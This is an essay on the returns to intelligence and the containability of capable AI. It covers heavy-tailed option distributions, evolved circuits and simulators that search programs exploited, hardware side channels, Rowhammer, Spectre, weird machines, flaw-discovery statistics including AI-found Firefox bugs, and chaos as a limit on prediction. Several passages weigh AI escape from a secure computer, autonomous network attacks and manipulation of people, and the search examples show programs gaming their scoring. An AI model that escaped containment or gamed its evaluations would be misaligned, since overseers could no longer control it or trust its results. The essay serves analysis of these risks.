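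An agent that discovers a new kind of option escapes this limit, because it starts drawing from a different distribution. Guzey and colleagues note that an economist studying the same question one or two centuries ago would have looked at mechanical gears, relays or vacuum tubes, with no way of knowing that transistors would replace them. Bloom expects progress in any one area to slow, and asks whether enough new areas keep appearing. The discovery of new kinds of option matters most to Yudkowsky's argument, and data on existing kinds are weak evidence about it.

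Many goals have a top payoff. A chess player, for example, can't do better than win. Suppose each plan an agent considers has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching such a goal, and the agent can tell which plans work. With 100 plans, it has about a 10% chance of finding one that works, and with 10,000 the chance is above 99.99%. Considering more plans helps a lot at first, but eventually adds almost nothing. If the goal is to escape from a secure computer, one success is enough, so concern about an escape doesn't depend on payoffs having a heavy tail.

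With repeated attempts, the score on a set of problems can approach its ceiling much more slowly than the chance of solving any one of them. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why. On a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many problems, that chance shrinks only as a power of the number of attempts, because some problems have a tiny chance of success on each attempt. More attempts therefore keep raising the score for a long time, but it can't pass 100%.

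Options may also resemble each other. Many of the ways to bribe a chess opponent, for example, fail together if the opponent is honest. If a million options have standard normal values with a correlation of 0.9 between any two, the best is worth only about 1.5 on average, about the same as the best of ten independent options.

### How to recognise a heavy tail

Biologists have a standard way to do this for mutations. *Quantifying the Evolutionary Constraints and Potential of Hepatitis C Virus NS5A Protein* fits a flexible curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to the benefits of mutations that help the virus by more than a threshold amount. One number, κ, sets the shape of the tail. If κ is negative, values stop at a ceiling. If it is zero, the tail is exponential, and if it is positive, the tail is heavy. In the examples above, κ is −1 for the uniform distribution, 0 for the normal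 and ½ for the Pareto. A statistical test then shows whether the data rule out κ = 0.

*Quantifying the Adaptive Potential of an Antibiotic Resistance Enzyme* reports that experiments on organisms already well adapted to their surroundings have mostly found exponential tails, with many small benefits and few large ones. The same pattern seems likely for small changes to other good designs, but the experiments are poor evidence about entirely new designs.

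Anyone applying the method elsewhere has to choose the measure of value beforehand. The hepatitis study uses the logarithm of relative fitness, and an exponential tail in the logarithm is a heavy tail in relative fitness itself. The researchers would also need to record failures as well as successes, and to count near-copies of one strategy as a single option. With such a record, a heavy tail would show up in the following ways:

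- The fitted κ is clearly above zero and stays there when the researchers raise the threshold.
- New records keep beating the old ones by a similar percentage, instead of by shrinking amounts.
- A plot of the best value against the number of options examined, with logarithmic scales on both axes, keeps rising in a roughly straight line.

This takes a lot of data, because a lognormal distribution can look like a Pareto until the sample is large. If the logarithm of the value is standard normal, the best of 100 options is typically worth about 12, as it is for the Pareto distribution in the table. (The Pareto's average of 18 is higher because of occasional very large values.) At a million options, the typical best is about 125 for the lognormal and 1,200 for the Pareto. Someone who had examined only a hundred options could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten about the value of the best of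 a million.

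## Physical effects found by automated search

Since the 1990s, engineers have let simple search programs design circuits, robots and scientific instruments. These projects have also tested, usually unintentionally, whether existing programs find strategies that experts had not listed. People who doubt that anyone can set limits on what a smarter agent could do often cite the stranger results.

The strength of such a result as evidence depends on what people had missed. The effect may be outside known physics, so that no existing theory predicts it. Physicists may understand the effect, but the simplified model that engineers work with may leave it out. Or the engineers' own equations may predict it, and people missed it only because nobody had tried the design.

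### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells a computer can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. He let a program choose the settings for a corner of 10 × 10 cells. Those settings take up 1,800 bits, which allows 2^1800, or about 10^542, configurations.

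The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the pulses, but Thompson provided no clock and no outside components. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million, and many people thought the task was impossible.

The program was a genetic algorithm that started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. To make the next generation, it kept the best string and produced 49 others by mixing and slightly altering existing ones, favoring those with higher scores.

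None of the first 50 circuits showed any ability to do the task. By generation 3,500 the output was correct except for rare spikes, which were gone by about generation 4,100. Thompson stopped the run at generation 5,000, after about 250,000 trials of five seconds each. It had taken two to three weeks.

To find the working parts, Thompson held cells at a constant output and checked whether performance suffered. The circuit turned out to use only 32 cells. Some of the cells that he couldn't hold constant had no wired path to the output. Interfering with one of them in the top-left corner caused stray pulses or a slight delay. Interfering with another badly disrupted the circuit, although that cell's own output went nowhere. (Two live signals did pass across it on their way to other cells.)

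Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic fields. Later tests showed that the cells lie on or beside the paths of signals whose timing is critical. The tests did not establish how the circuit measures pulse length. One candidate is parasitic capacitance, the unintended ability of wires and transistors to store a small charge.

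This effect was outside the designer's model. Engineers treat the cells as logic gates, which output either 0 or 1. The cells are really amplifiers made of transistors, and they behave like gates only if the designer follows certain rules for connecting them. The program had no such rules. Although the exact mechanism is uncertain, all the serious candidates involve ordinary electronics.

The circuit also comes close to strong uncontainability, since an engineer with the complete list of settings would have predicted failure. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips worked. But the facts the engineer lacked concerned one type of chip, and perhaps one piece of silicon. The program exploited them through a quarter of a million physical trials, which fits Amodei and Luuk's view that experiments are hard to replace, although these experiments happened to be very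 quick.

### A radio in place of an oscillator

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), describe a similar search that did not go as intended. Layzell had built a board on which a computer could connect ten transistors through programmable switches. He wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady wave, without the capacitors that normally set the timing. Networks of transistors almost never oscillate by chance, so he also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was noise, to give the search something to build on.

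Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. But some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. They were amplifying radio waves from the laboratory's PCs, and those waves stayed steady for the two milliseconds each test lasted. The copper tracks on the board served as an aerial, connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms.

An affordance is something a physical system can be used to do, whether or not its designer intended it. The board's affordances included receiving radio. Physicists have understood radio since the 19th century, but Layzell's model of the experiment left this affordance out.

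Bird and Layzell know of only one earlier device that built its own sensor in this way. In 1958 Gordon Pask passed current through a dish of ferrous sulphate, and threads of iron grew between the electrodes. He supplied more current whenever the device responded as he wanted, and after about half a day of this training it could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

They argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because a programmer has to specify in advance how each outside influence affects the circuit and would have left out the PCs as irrelevant. If they are right, a program that tests its designs on real hardware can find effects outside the designer's model, while one that uses a simulator can find only designs that the model already predicts, or mistakes in the model.

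### Robots and faulty simulators

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who use methods like Thompson's. In one, a team wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage. Their program used a simulator to find the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The team assumed the robot couldn't walk if its feet never touched the ground, but the program found a gait in which it flips onto its back and walks on its elbows. This gait relied only on the simulator's ordinary mechanics, and was unexpected only because people don't usually think of walking that way.

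In another experiment, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for real two-wheeled robots with two light sensors. Designers habitually use the textbook solution, which steers smoothly towards a lamp. Many of the evolved robots spun their way there instead. Spinning looks wasteful, but it still worked at high speed, coped better with differences between individual robots, and left robots stuck in corners less often.

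In a third case, the search exploited a flaw in a simulator rather than a real physical effect. Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and almost at once it got nearly perfect scores. The software applied an enormous braking force, which produced a number too large for the simulator to store, so the recorded force rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore scored the landings as perfectly gentle, though they would have been disastrous on a real ship.

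### Gravitational-wave detectors and radio chips

More recent searches use far more computing power, and most run in simulators. LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, sends laser light down two perpendicular arms four kilometres long and detects tiny changes in their relative length. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025) describes a search for better layouts of LIGO's lasers, mirrors and beam splitters.

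Ten such components allow more than 100 million layouts, too many to try one by one. So the three physicists built a template, a grid of mirrors and beam splitters in which a component effectively disappears at extreme settings. Their program could then choose a layout by adjusting up to a few hundred numbers. It did this from thousands of starting points, using about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

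They compared the layouts with Voyager, a planned successor to the present detectors, after optimising its settings for each type of signal so that any remaining advantage had to come from the layout. They found more than 50 better layouts. For the signals that follow a merger of two neutron stars, the best was on average 4.1 times as sensitive. A detector that can detect signals from 4.1 times as far away covers about 69 times the volume of space (4.1³) and should record roughly 69 times as many events.

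These gains are simulated, and the comparison left out thermal noise. When Krenn and colleagues added it, the designs with very short cavities had "unacceptably high" noise, so they reworked those designs with longer cavities. The all-purpose design still needs better mirror coatings to deliver its full benefit. The program also exploited its test, much as Layzell's circuits did. If it checked sensitivity at fewer than 100 frequencies, it produced useless detectors that were excellent at exactly those frequencies.

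The simulator contained only established optics and mechanics, and the physicists could trace most of the tricks to known ideas, such as using the pressure of light on a mirror as a spring. The designs therefore departed from human habit rather than from known physics. That habit had persisted even though, as the physicist Aephraim Steinberg points out in a quotation in Marginal Revolution's *AI and the Detection of Gravity Waves* (2025), thousands of people have thought hard about LIGO for 40 years. Rana Adhikari, one of the three designers, estimates there that LIGO would have been 10 or 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had had these insights. By the same cubic rule, it would have detected a third to a half more events, which is a valuable gain but far short of 69 times as many.

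Designing radio chips normally takes years of expertise and relies on a limited stock of hand-made templates. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents deep-learning models that produce designs in minutes, including complete broadband circuits, and describes the result as access to a "previously inaccessible design space".

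*Generative Deep-Learning Design of Single- and Dual-Polarized Four-Port MIMO Antennas* (2026) divides an antenna into pixels, trains a neural network to predict how any pattern of pixels will behave between 5 and 8 GHz, and uses a genetic algorithm to search those predictions for good patterns. *Large-scale data-driven inverse EM design based on metacircuit-embedded surface* describes three patterned sheets that were designed by automated search and then manufactured to control radio waves. Each was intended to beat the published record, and the paper reports a designed bandwidth of 54% for one of them. Both projects rely on conventional electromagnetics, so the programs again departed from design habits rather than from known physics.

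| Case | Where the program tested designs | What people had missed |
|---|---|---|
| Tone circuit | Real chip | Outside the designer's model: logic cells acting as analogue amplifiers |
| Evolved radio | Real transistors | Outside the designer's model: radio waves from nearby PCs |
| Spinning robots | Real robots | Outside human habit |
| Elbow-walking robot | Simulator | Outside human habit |
| Carrier landing | Simulator | A programming error, with no physical effect |
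| Gravitational-wave detectors | Simulator | Outside human habit |
| Radio chips and antennas | A neural network's predictions | Outside human habit |

No case in the table lies outside known physics. Searches run in a simulator could hardly have found such a case, and the two that used electronic hardware worked with some of the best-understood materials. The table is therefore weak evidence about what a search might find in a less familiar system, such as a living cell. It does support the more modest claim that experts' working descriptions leave out usable effects, even in systems that people built.

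### Why a weak searcher can surprise people

Thompson's genetic algorithm had no concept of a tone, and it surprised people because it didn't need to understand its designs. Thompson explains that an engineer designing such a circuit on paper would have to solve equations for the interactions between every piece of metal and silicon in it. Nobody can do that, so engineers divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts affect one another. This makes design manageable but excludes most of the search space. A program that measures what each configuration does doesn't need those restrictions.

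People also start from designs they can explain, which may be rare. Suppose that a share *a* of all possible designs work in an unfamiliar way and a share *b* work in the familiar one. A program that draws designs at random finds an unfamiliar one first with probability

a / (a + b).

If *a* is 1% and *b* is 0.01%, this is about 99%. Watson and Ficici found something similar when they analysed their robots. Settings that make a robot spin towards the light fill a very large part of the space, while the textbook design needs a delicate balance and fills a tiny part, so the unfamiliar solution was easier to find.

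These results fit Yudkowsky's point that a program can surprise people without being more competent than they are. They also fall short of Vingean uncertainty, because the programs' users had little reason to be confident of success. Half of Layzell's runs failed. Thompson's earlier attempts failed too, because the scoring depended only on whether the voltage was above a threshold, so small improvements earned no credit. Showing superior competence requires comparing the results with good human designs made under the same constraints. The detector study included an attempt at such a comparison, at least in simulation. Thompson thinks his circuit takes up much less silicon than a human designer would need, but concedes that a genius might prove him wrong.

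The programs also depended on people to set up the problem. Krenn and colleagues say their method needs a huge search space, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a clearly defined goal. (Mathematics often meets these conditions, and automated search has set records there.) Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* (2025) reports that humans are still "doing a lot of baby-sitting".

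A defender of richness can answer that this strengthens the point. If blind variation finds options that experts missed, a smarter agent should find at least as many, since it could run the same genetic algorithm and then think about the output. That seems right if the agent has the same hardware and time. The search results confirm that unlisted options exist in these domains, but it is unclear how much better than the algorithm the smarter agent would do, because both might be limited by the same five-second trials.

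### Selective reporting

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on specialist mailing lists for surprising stories and chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. They call the collection a "greatest hits". Nobody counted the runs that failed or produced something ordinary, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often a search produces a surprise. Rediscoveries, for example, make poor anecdotes, but Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that a number of algorithms arrived at designs that other inventors had already patented.

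Publication also creates a bias in the other direction. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually treat a surprise as a bug, fix it, and publish only the final successful experiment. The scientific literature may therefore underreport surprises, while the anecdotes that circulate are unusually good ones. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey to measure how common surprises are. This would help, but the results would still depend on what researchers remember expecting.

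Retellings can also exaggerate these results. Lehman and colleagues write that Thompson's circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of his laboratory, but his own measurements show that it was less sensitive than that. The chip was at about 31°C during the search, and the circuit worked perfectly across the 10°C range it had been exposed to during the search. When he heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows, the output for one of the tones flickered for a small fraction of the time.

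### How often a surprise becomes a dependable tool

The circuit was still fragile by engineering standards. When Thompson moved it to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and it did worse on other chips of the same type. But another circuit from the final generation was within 0.1% of perfect in the new corner, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

Layzell's oscillators were more delicate. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while connected to the oscilloscope measuring them, because it gave them a path to ground.

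These cases all arise because a search selects whatever works during its tests, so its designs can come to rely on anything that stays constant throughout the tests, such as the presence of a soldering iron. Thompson proposed testing every circuit on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that the search would favor only effects common to all of them. He hoped, but was not certain, that this would work. Bird and Layzell warn that constraining circuits to make them easier to understand also gives up some of the benefits of unconventional design.

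Nobody seems to have counted how many surprising effects became dependable tools. Among the cases here, the tone circuit and the radio used effects outside the designer's model, and both remained laboratory curiosities. Designs that only departed from human habit have done better, probably because engineers can calculate in advance when they will fail. The gaits that the six-legged robot's program found in simulation let a real robot adapt to damage in under two minutes. *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design*, a May 2026 announcement from the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering, reports that its machine-designed circuits keep performing well despite small manufacturing variations, which Thompson's circuit could not do. However, this is the college's own account.

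Understanding a surprising design makes it more useful. MELVIN, an earlier program of Krenn's, proposed experiments in quantum physics that took him and his colleagues days or weeks to decipher. According to Scientific American, once they understood one of its solutions, they could immediately generalise it. Other teams have since begun to carry out the experiments. The braking software from Feldt's carrier landing was worthless, but the episode helped start a field in which engineers deliberately run such searches to find faults in programs.

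Thompson's circuit was too fragile for production, because a manufacturer needs an effect that works on every chip, in any weather, for years. That fragility would be much less of an obstacle for an intruder, who may need the effect to work only once, on one machine.

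## What attackers find in computers that designers did not model

Computers are a good test of the argument from richness because people build them to follow written rules. A processor's manual specifies what each instruction does, and a program's code specifies which instructions to run. If we can't list everything an attacker might do with such a machine, we probably can't do so for a hospital or a stock market either. Software projects have also kept dated records of security flaws for decades, so this evidence is easier to count than anecdotes about evolved circuits.

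A cipher on paper, like logical chess, consists only of its rules. Running it on a chip, like playing chess in a real room, adds physical properties that the rules don't describe. The chip takes time, draws power and sits next to other components, and attackers have exploited all three.

### Effects outside the rules

Designers of ciphers used to assume that an attacker sees only the messages that go in and come out. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that the time a device takes can also reveal its secret key, because some steps take longer for some keys than for others. Suppose a lock has a secret code of eight letters, checks each guess from left to right, and stops at the first wrong letter. An attacker who learns only whether each guess is right may need 26^8 guesses, about 209 billion. If the attacker can also tell how long the lock spent checking, they can work out the code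 one letter at a time, in at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses.

In 1999 Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun did the same with a chip's power use, which varies slightly with the data the chip is handling. Designers had assumed that an observer could learn nothing from this variation. Random noise may hide the difference in any single measurement, but averaging n measurements divides the noise by √n, so averaging 10,000 makes it a hundred times smaller.

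Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in one of many closely packed rows of cells. Designers assumed that reading one row does not change the others. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues reported that repeatedly reading a row can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect now called Rowhammer. They produced such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules tested. A program may therefore be able to change data that it has no permission to access.

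Spectre, a family of attacks published in January 2018, exploits guesses that processors make to save time. Since the 1990s, processors have guessed what a program will do next, started on the work early, and discarded the results if the guess was wrong. The discarded work still changes which data sit in the processor's fast temporary memory, and an attacker can detect the change through timing measurements and use it to learn secrets. Designers had assumed that discarded work left no usable trace.

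These effects were outside the designers' model but well within known science, as in Thompson's tone circuit. But they work on large numbers of commercial devices, which his circuit did not, so attackers can use them reliably. These four cases are famous because they succeeded, so they don't show how often a search for such effects succeeds.

Experts can also know about an effect and still misjudge it. The security researcher Thomas Dullien recalls in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* that much of the field was convinced attackers could do nothing useful with random bit flips. In 2015 he and Mark Seaborn used Rowhammer bit flips to take control of a computer's operating system. This comes close to strong uncontainability, since people had seen the flaw and did not expect an attack based on it to work. But other people found a working attack within about a year.

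### Weird machines

Dullien's paper offers a general account of how attackers turn a small fault into control. The term "weird machine" comes from an earlier talk, which described attackers as finding and programming an unplanned machine inside their target, according to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*

Dullien represents a programmer's idea of what software should do as an intended machine, with a definite set of states and rules for moving between them. The program is an attempt to imitate that machine on a general-purpose computer. Some states of the computer correspond to states of the intended machine, and others occur briefly on the way from one to the next. Any other state is a weird state. A computer can enter one through a programming mistake, a hardware fault such as Rowhammer, or an error in copying the program.

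The program usually keeps running, applying its normal steps to data its programmers never planned for. Each input from the attacker then works like an instruction to a new computer, called the weird machine. Nobody designed this machine, so the attacker has to discover what its instructions do. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that breaks one of the intended machine's security rules.

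Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of numbers, each a password and a secret. Anyone who sends the right password gets the secret, and the server then deletes the pair. Passwords are 32 bits long, so an attacker who makes n requests should have at most an n in 2^32 chance of getting somebody else's secret. Dullien lets the attacker pause the server at any moment and flip one bit of its memory, an unrealistically strong power, except in the seven cells that serve as the processor's registers.

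He wrote two versions of the server. One links its records into a chain, with each record holding the address of the next. Flipping a bit can shift an address by one cell, so the server reads a record from the wrong place and treats a secret as a password. After a few ordinary requests, the server overwrites the victim's password with a number the attacker can predict, and the attacker collects the secret.

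The other version keeps the pairs in a plain list of slots. Dullien proves that flipping a bit there gains the attacker almost nothing. In most cases the flip turns one legitimate pair into another. It can also produce either of two weird states, a duplicate password or a secret equal to zero, but neither helps. An attacker who can't flip bits could achieve the same results with at most 10,000 extra requests. With 2^32 possible passwords (about 4.3 billion), 10,000 extra guesses raise the chance of success by about two in a million.

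The toy computer has 65,536 memory cells of 32 bits, which allows 2^2,097,152 possible memory states. Nobody could check these one by one, but the proof covers all of them, as well as every sequence of requests. People can therefore bound what an attacker can do even when the search space is huge, provided the design is simple enough to reason about.

The proof covers only a program of 45 lines, a single flipped bit, and an idealised computer with no clock or power supply for an attacker to measure. Real software rarely has a complete description of what it should do, so there is often no intended machine to compare it with. The safe version is also slower, because it must search all 5,000 slots to establish that a password isn't there. Dullien thinks programs that can't be exploited are the exception when an attacker has enough time to prepare, and that even a program consisting of little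 more than a linked list gives the attacker enough freedom to exploit it.

### Does the supply of flaws run out?

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* found little sign that people use up the supply of flaws in a program by steadily removing them. Its data were consistent with people finding flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate for years. Depletion would shrink an attacker's options, and extra skill would eventually stop helping.

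In 2006, Ozment and Schechter replied in *Milk or Wine* with a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. They traced each of 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years to the version that introduced it. Of these, 87 were already present in the first version they studied, and at least 61% of the code had not changed since then. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, but it still took at least 2.6 years for half of them to be reported.

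A falling rate doesn't mean that the flaws will run out. The statistical model that fitted best has the form

expected rate after n discoveries = initial rate × e^(−θn),

where θ sets how quickly the rate falls. The estimated rate dropped from 0.051 flaws a day to 0.024, so each discovery lowered it by a little under 1%. On this curve, finding as many flaws again would take about 16 years, and the same number after that about 34. The rate never reaches zero, and the expected total has no upper limit. Ozment and Schechter also report that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, but it is hard to see what the total would be in a model where the number keeps growing.

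They couldn't measure how hard people were searching either. Reports might have fallen because fewer people were searching, or because searchers had moved on to newer code. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, the number of people contributing security fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. Counts of flaws may therefore partly reflect how much work people put in.

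New code also brings new flaws. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 and Firefox from 2011 to 2020. The number of known flaws per line of code fell in both, but newly written code was not reliably safer than older code had been. They warn that the figures for recent versions are probably too low, because people had less time to find their flaws.

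### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Another way to judge how many flaws there are to find is to see how often separate searchers find the same one, since frequent overlap suggests a small number. Two studies from 2017 reached different conclusions.

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, had rare access to a private collection of more than 200 exploits for "zero-day" flaws, which have no public fix. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaw became public. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicate reports, mostly of serious flaws, in the records of four software projects. CyberScoop reports the first study's 90-day and 14-year figures.

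| Flaws | Period | Share that someone else found |
|---|---|---|
| Private collection (Ablon and Bogart) | 90 days | 0.87% |
| Private collection | 1 year | 5.7% |
| Private collection | 14 years | 40% |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library (Herr and colleagues) | First report to public fix | 3.4% |
| Chrome | First report to public fix | 10.8% |
| Firefox | First report to public fix | 14% |
| Android | First report to public fix | 21.9% |

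Much of the difference comes from what the two studies counted. People who report flaws to Chrome or Android often examine the same new release with similar tools, and in both projects more than 60% of the duplicates arrived within a month of the first report. The private collection belonged to skilled developers who kept their findings secret. A rediscovery counted only if the other finder made the flaw public, so the data would omit a rival who also kept it secret.

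Even within the private collection, the rate depends on the method of counting. About a quarter of the exploits lasted no more than a year and a half, a loss of roughly 17% a year, which is three times the 5.7% in the table. Exploits may stop working for reasons other than rediscovery, such as a rewrite of the code, but it still seems unwise to treat 5.7% as the natural rate of rediscovery.

Searchers also influence one another. Herr and colleagues note that Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until two teams independently found it within days of each other. If people tend to look in the same places at the same time, their findings can overlap heavily even when many flaws remain.

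A low overlap is ambiguous too. In slides for a joint conference session, Ablon, Herr and colleagues offer two explanations: flaws are dense, or they are hard to find. If flaws are dense, even mediocre attackers have plenty to choose from, and being smarter may add little. But a better searcher could gain a lot if flaws are few and hard to find. To tell these apart, we need to see what a much stronger searcher finds in software that people have already searched thoroughly.

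### Flaws found by AI

Mozilla had a similar experience with Firefox in 2026. It first searched for security flaws with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and fixed 22 as a result in Firefox 148. It then used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model with restricted access. Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws from that search, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It rates a flaw as high if normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger it, even if no one has built a working attack.

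According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. One of them had gone undetected through 20 years of human review and automated testing.

Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) describes a debate, before these results, over whether Anthropic was merely building hype about the model's abilities, and presents Mozilla's numbers as important new data. Mozilla was Anthropic's partner in the project, so it isn't a neutral judge. But it had to write a fix for every flaw it counted, which is a reason to take the total seriously.

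The results also extend beyond browsers. Genewein and colleagues, citing OpenAI, mention AI runs that found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted fixes for them. All were flaws that let someone with limited access to a computer gain more. The figure is OpenAI's own and reported second-hand, so it deserves less weight than Mozilla's.

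The jump from 22 flaws to 271 isn't a reliable measure of the returns to intelligence, because Mozilla may have given the second model more computing time, better tools or more code to examine. But it does suggest that a great many flaws remained after years of searching by people and a first pass by a good model. It also helps explain the low rates of rediscovery, since there were evidently many more flaws than people had found.

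### Are the flaws finite and within human reach?

Mozilla says it has seen no flaw from Mythos that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. Digital Citizen's *Claude Mythos Found 271 Vulnerabilities in Firefox* reports that Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that the model can find every category of flaw that people can. Holley's statement means that the model is no worse than the best people, while Mozilla's means that it has not surpassed them so far, at least in the kinds of flaw it finds.

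If Mozilla is right, these flaws were unlisted but not strongly uncontainable, since its engineers understood each one well enough to fix it. Still, it is easy to say that an expert could have found a flaw after someone has pointed it out, and no expert had reported the 20-year-old one to Mozilla. There are few elite researchers and a great deal of code, so a searcher with no more insight than they have can still find hundreds of flaws they missed if it is much faster and easier to copy.

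Holley goes further and predicts that defenders will find all the flaws, because "the defects are finite". They must be finite in one sense, since Firefox has a finite amount of code, but chess also has a finite number of positions and nobody has searched them all. It matters more whether defenders can find flaws faster than attackers find them and programmers add new ones.

A simple model shows when Holley could be right. Suppose a program has N flaws. The defender finds and fixes a share d of them before release, and the attacker, searching independently, would find a share a. The attacker can then expect to find

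N × (1 − d) × a

usable flaws. Take N = 100. If both sides find 10% of the flaws, the attacker ends up with 9. If both find 50%, the attacker gets 25, and if both find 99%, only about 1. Better tools on both sides therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later. But an attacker who finds 99% against a defender's 50% gets about 50, so the defender needs access to tools about as good as the attacker's. If both use the same model and it finds the same flaws each time, the attacker does even worse than the formula suggests.

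Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. The developers in Ablon and Bogart's study took a median of 22 days to turn an exploitable flaw into a working exploit. AI may be shortening the later steps too. The Next Web reports that the UK's AI Security Institute confirmed Mythos can carry out multi-stage attacks on networks by itself.

Continued use of AI on Firefox will test Holley's prediction. If the same model, using the same amount of computing, finds fewer flaws in each new release, then fewer are left that it can find. A more capable model might then find more, as Mythos did after Opus 4.6. Even a search that found every mistake in Firefox's code would not have revealed Rowhammer or Spectre, because those flaws were in the hardware.

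## Chaos and the limits of prediction

The flaws in Firefox stayed hidden because nobody had searched the code well enough, but some things can't be predicted no matter how well anyone searches. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so two nearly identical starts soon lead to very different outcomes. Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions. It gives people who believe in a low ceiling on the returns to intelligence a limit that holds for every agent and covers strategies nobody has thought of, which their arguments usually lack.

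### The prediction horizon

Suppose we measure the starting state of a chaotic system with a small error ε₀. After a time t, the error has grown to about

ε(t) = ε₀ × e^(λt),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. If a prediction becomes useless once the error reaches some size Δ, we can solve for the time T at which that happens:

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε₀).

Measuring ten times more precisely adds (ln 10)/λ to the prediction horizon T, or about 3.3 times as long as an error takes to double. The gain is the same however precise the measurement already was, so each further extension of that length requires another tenfold increase in precision. Heninger and Johnson note that short-range weather forecasts have improved roughly linearly over time. They guess that this is because computing power has grown exponentially while the problem gets exponentially harder.

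### Twelve bounces

Jeffrey Heninger works through the example of pinball in a post for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He simplifies the game to three round disks on a flat, frictionless board, so the ball never slows down. The aim is to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is at least 5 cm.

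Take two parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. They hit the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, where the surface faces directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles this angle, so the paths leave the disk at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the time they reach the next disk, they are at least

L × 2d/R = 5d

apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 5, and N bounces multiply it by at least 5^N. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. If one path would hit the next disk in the centre, the other would now miss it entirely.

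Predicting one more bounce requires measuring the ball's position five times more precisely. Someone who knows the position to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Knowing it a million times more precisely, to within an atom's width, raises this only to about 12. Extra thinking doesn't help, because anyone can draw the path from a given starting position with a straightedge and compass. This distinguishes chaos from computational irreducibility, where the calculation itself is the obstacle.

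The figure of 12 bounces is less certain than the reasoning behind it. Heninger treats an atom's width as the finest precision quantum mechanics allows, but the limit is much finer for something as heavy as a pinball. Under the uncertainty principle, an 80-gram ball moving at one metre a second could have a position error of only about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would allow about 22 bounces to be predicted. This correction makes the precision ten million times finer but less than doubles the number of predictable bounces.

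### What Heninger and Johnson infer

Heninger and Johnson conclude that chaos lets us prove ceilings on some abilities. Headroom can be small even where people perform badly, if nobody could ever do the task well, as with predicting the thirteenth bounce. They list the arguments about AI that this might affect in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023):

- Humans may be closer to the best possible performance than people assume, wherever success depends on predicting a chaotic system.
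- Emulating a particular brain may be impossible. Chaos in neurons typically makes errors grow substantially in less than a second, so even a near-perfect copy would soon stop matching the original.
- Manipulating people may be harder, because an AI couldn't try out messages on an accurate copy of someone and pick the one that is sure to work.
- Some more exotic threats and bargains would fail too, such as threatening to torture exact copies of a person, since they require very accurate models of other minds.

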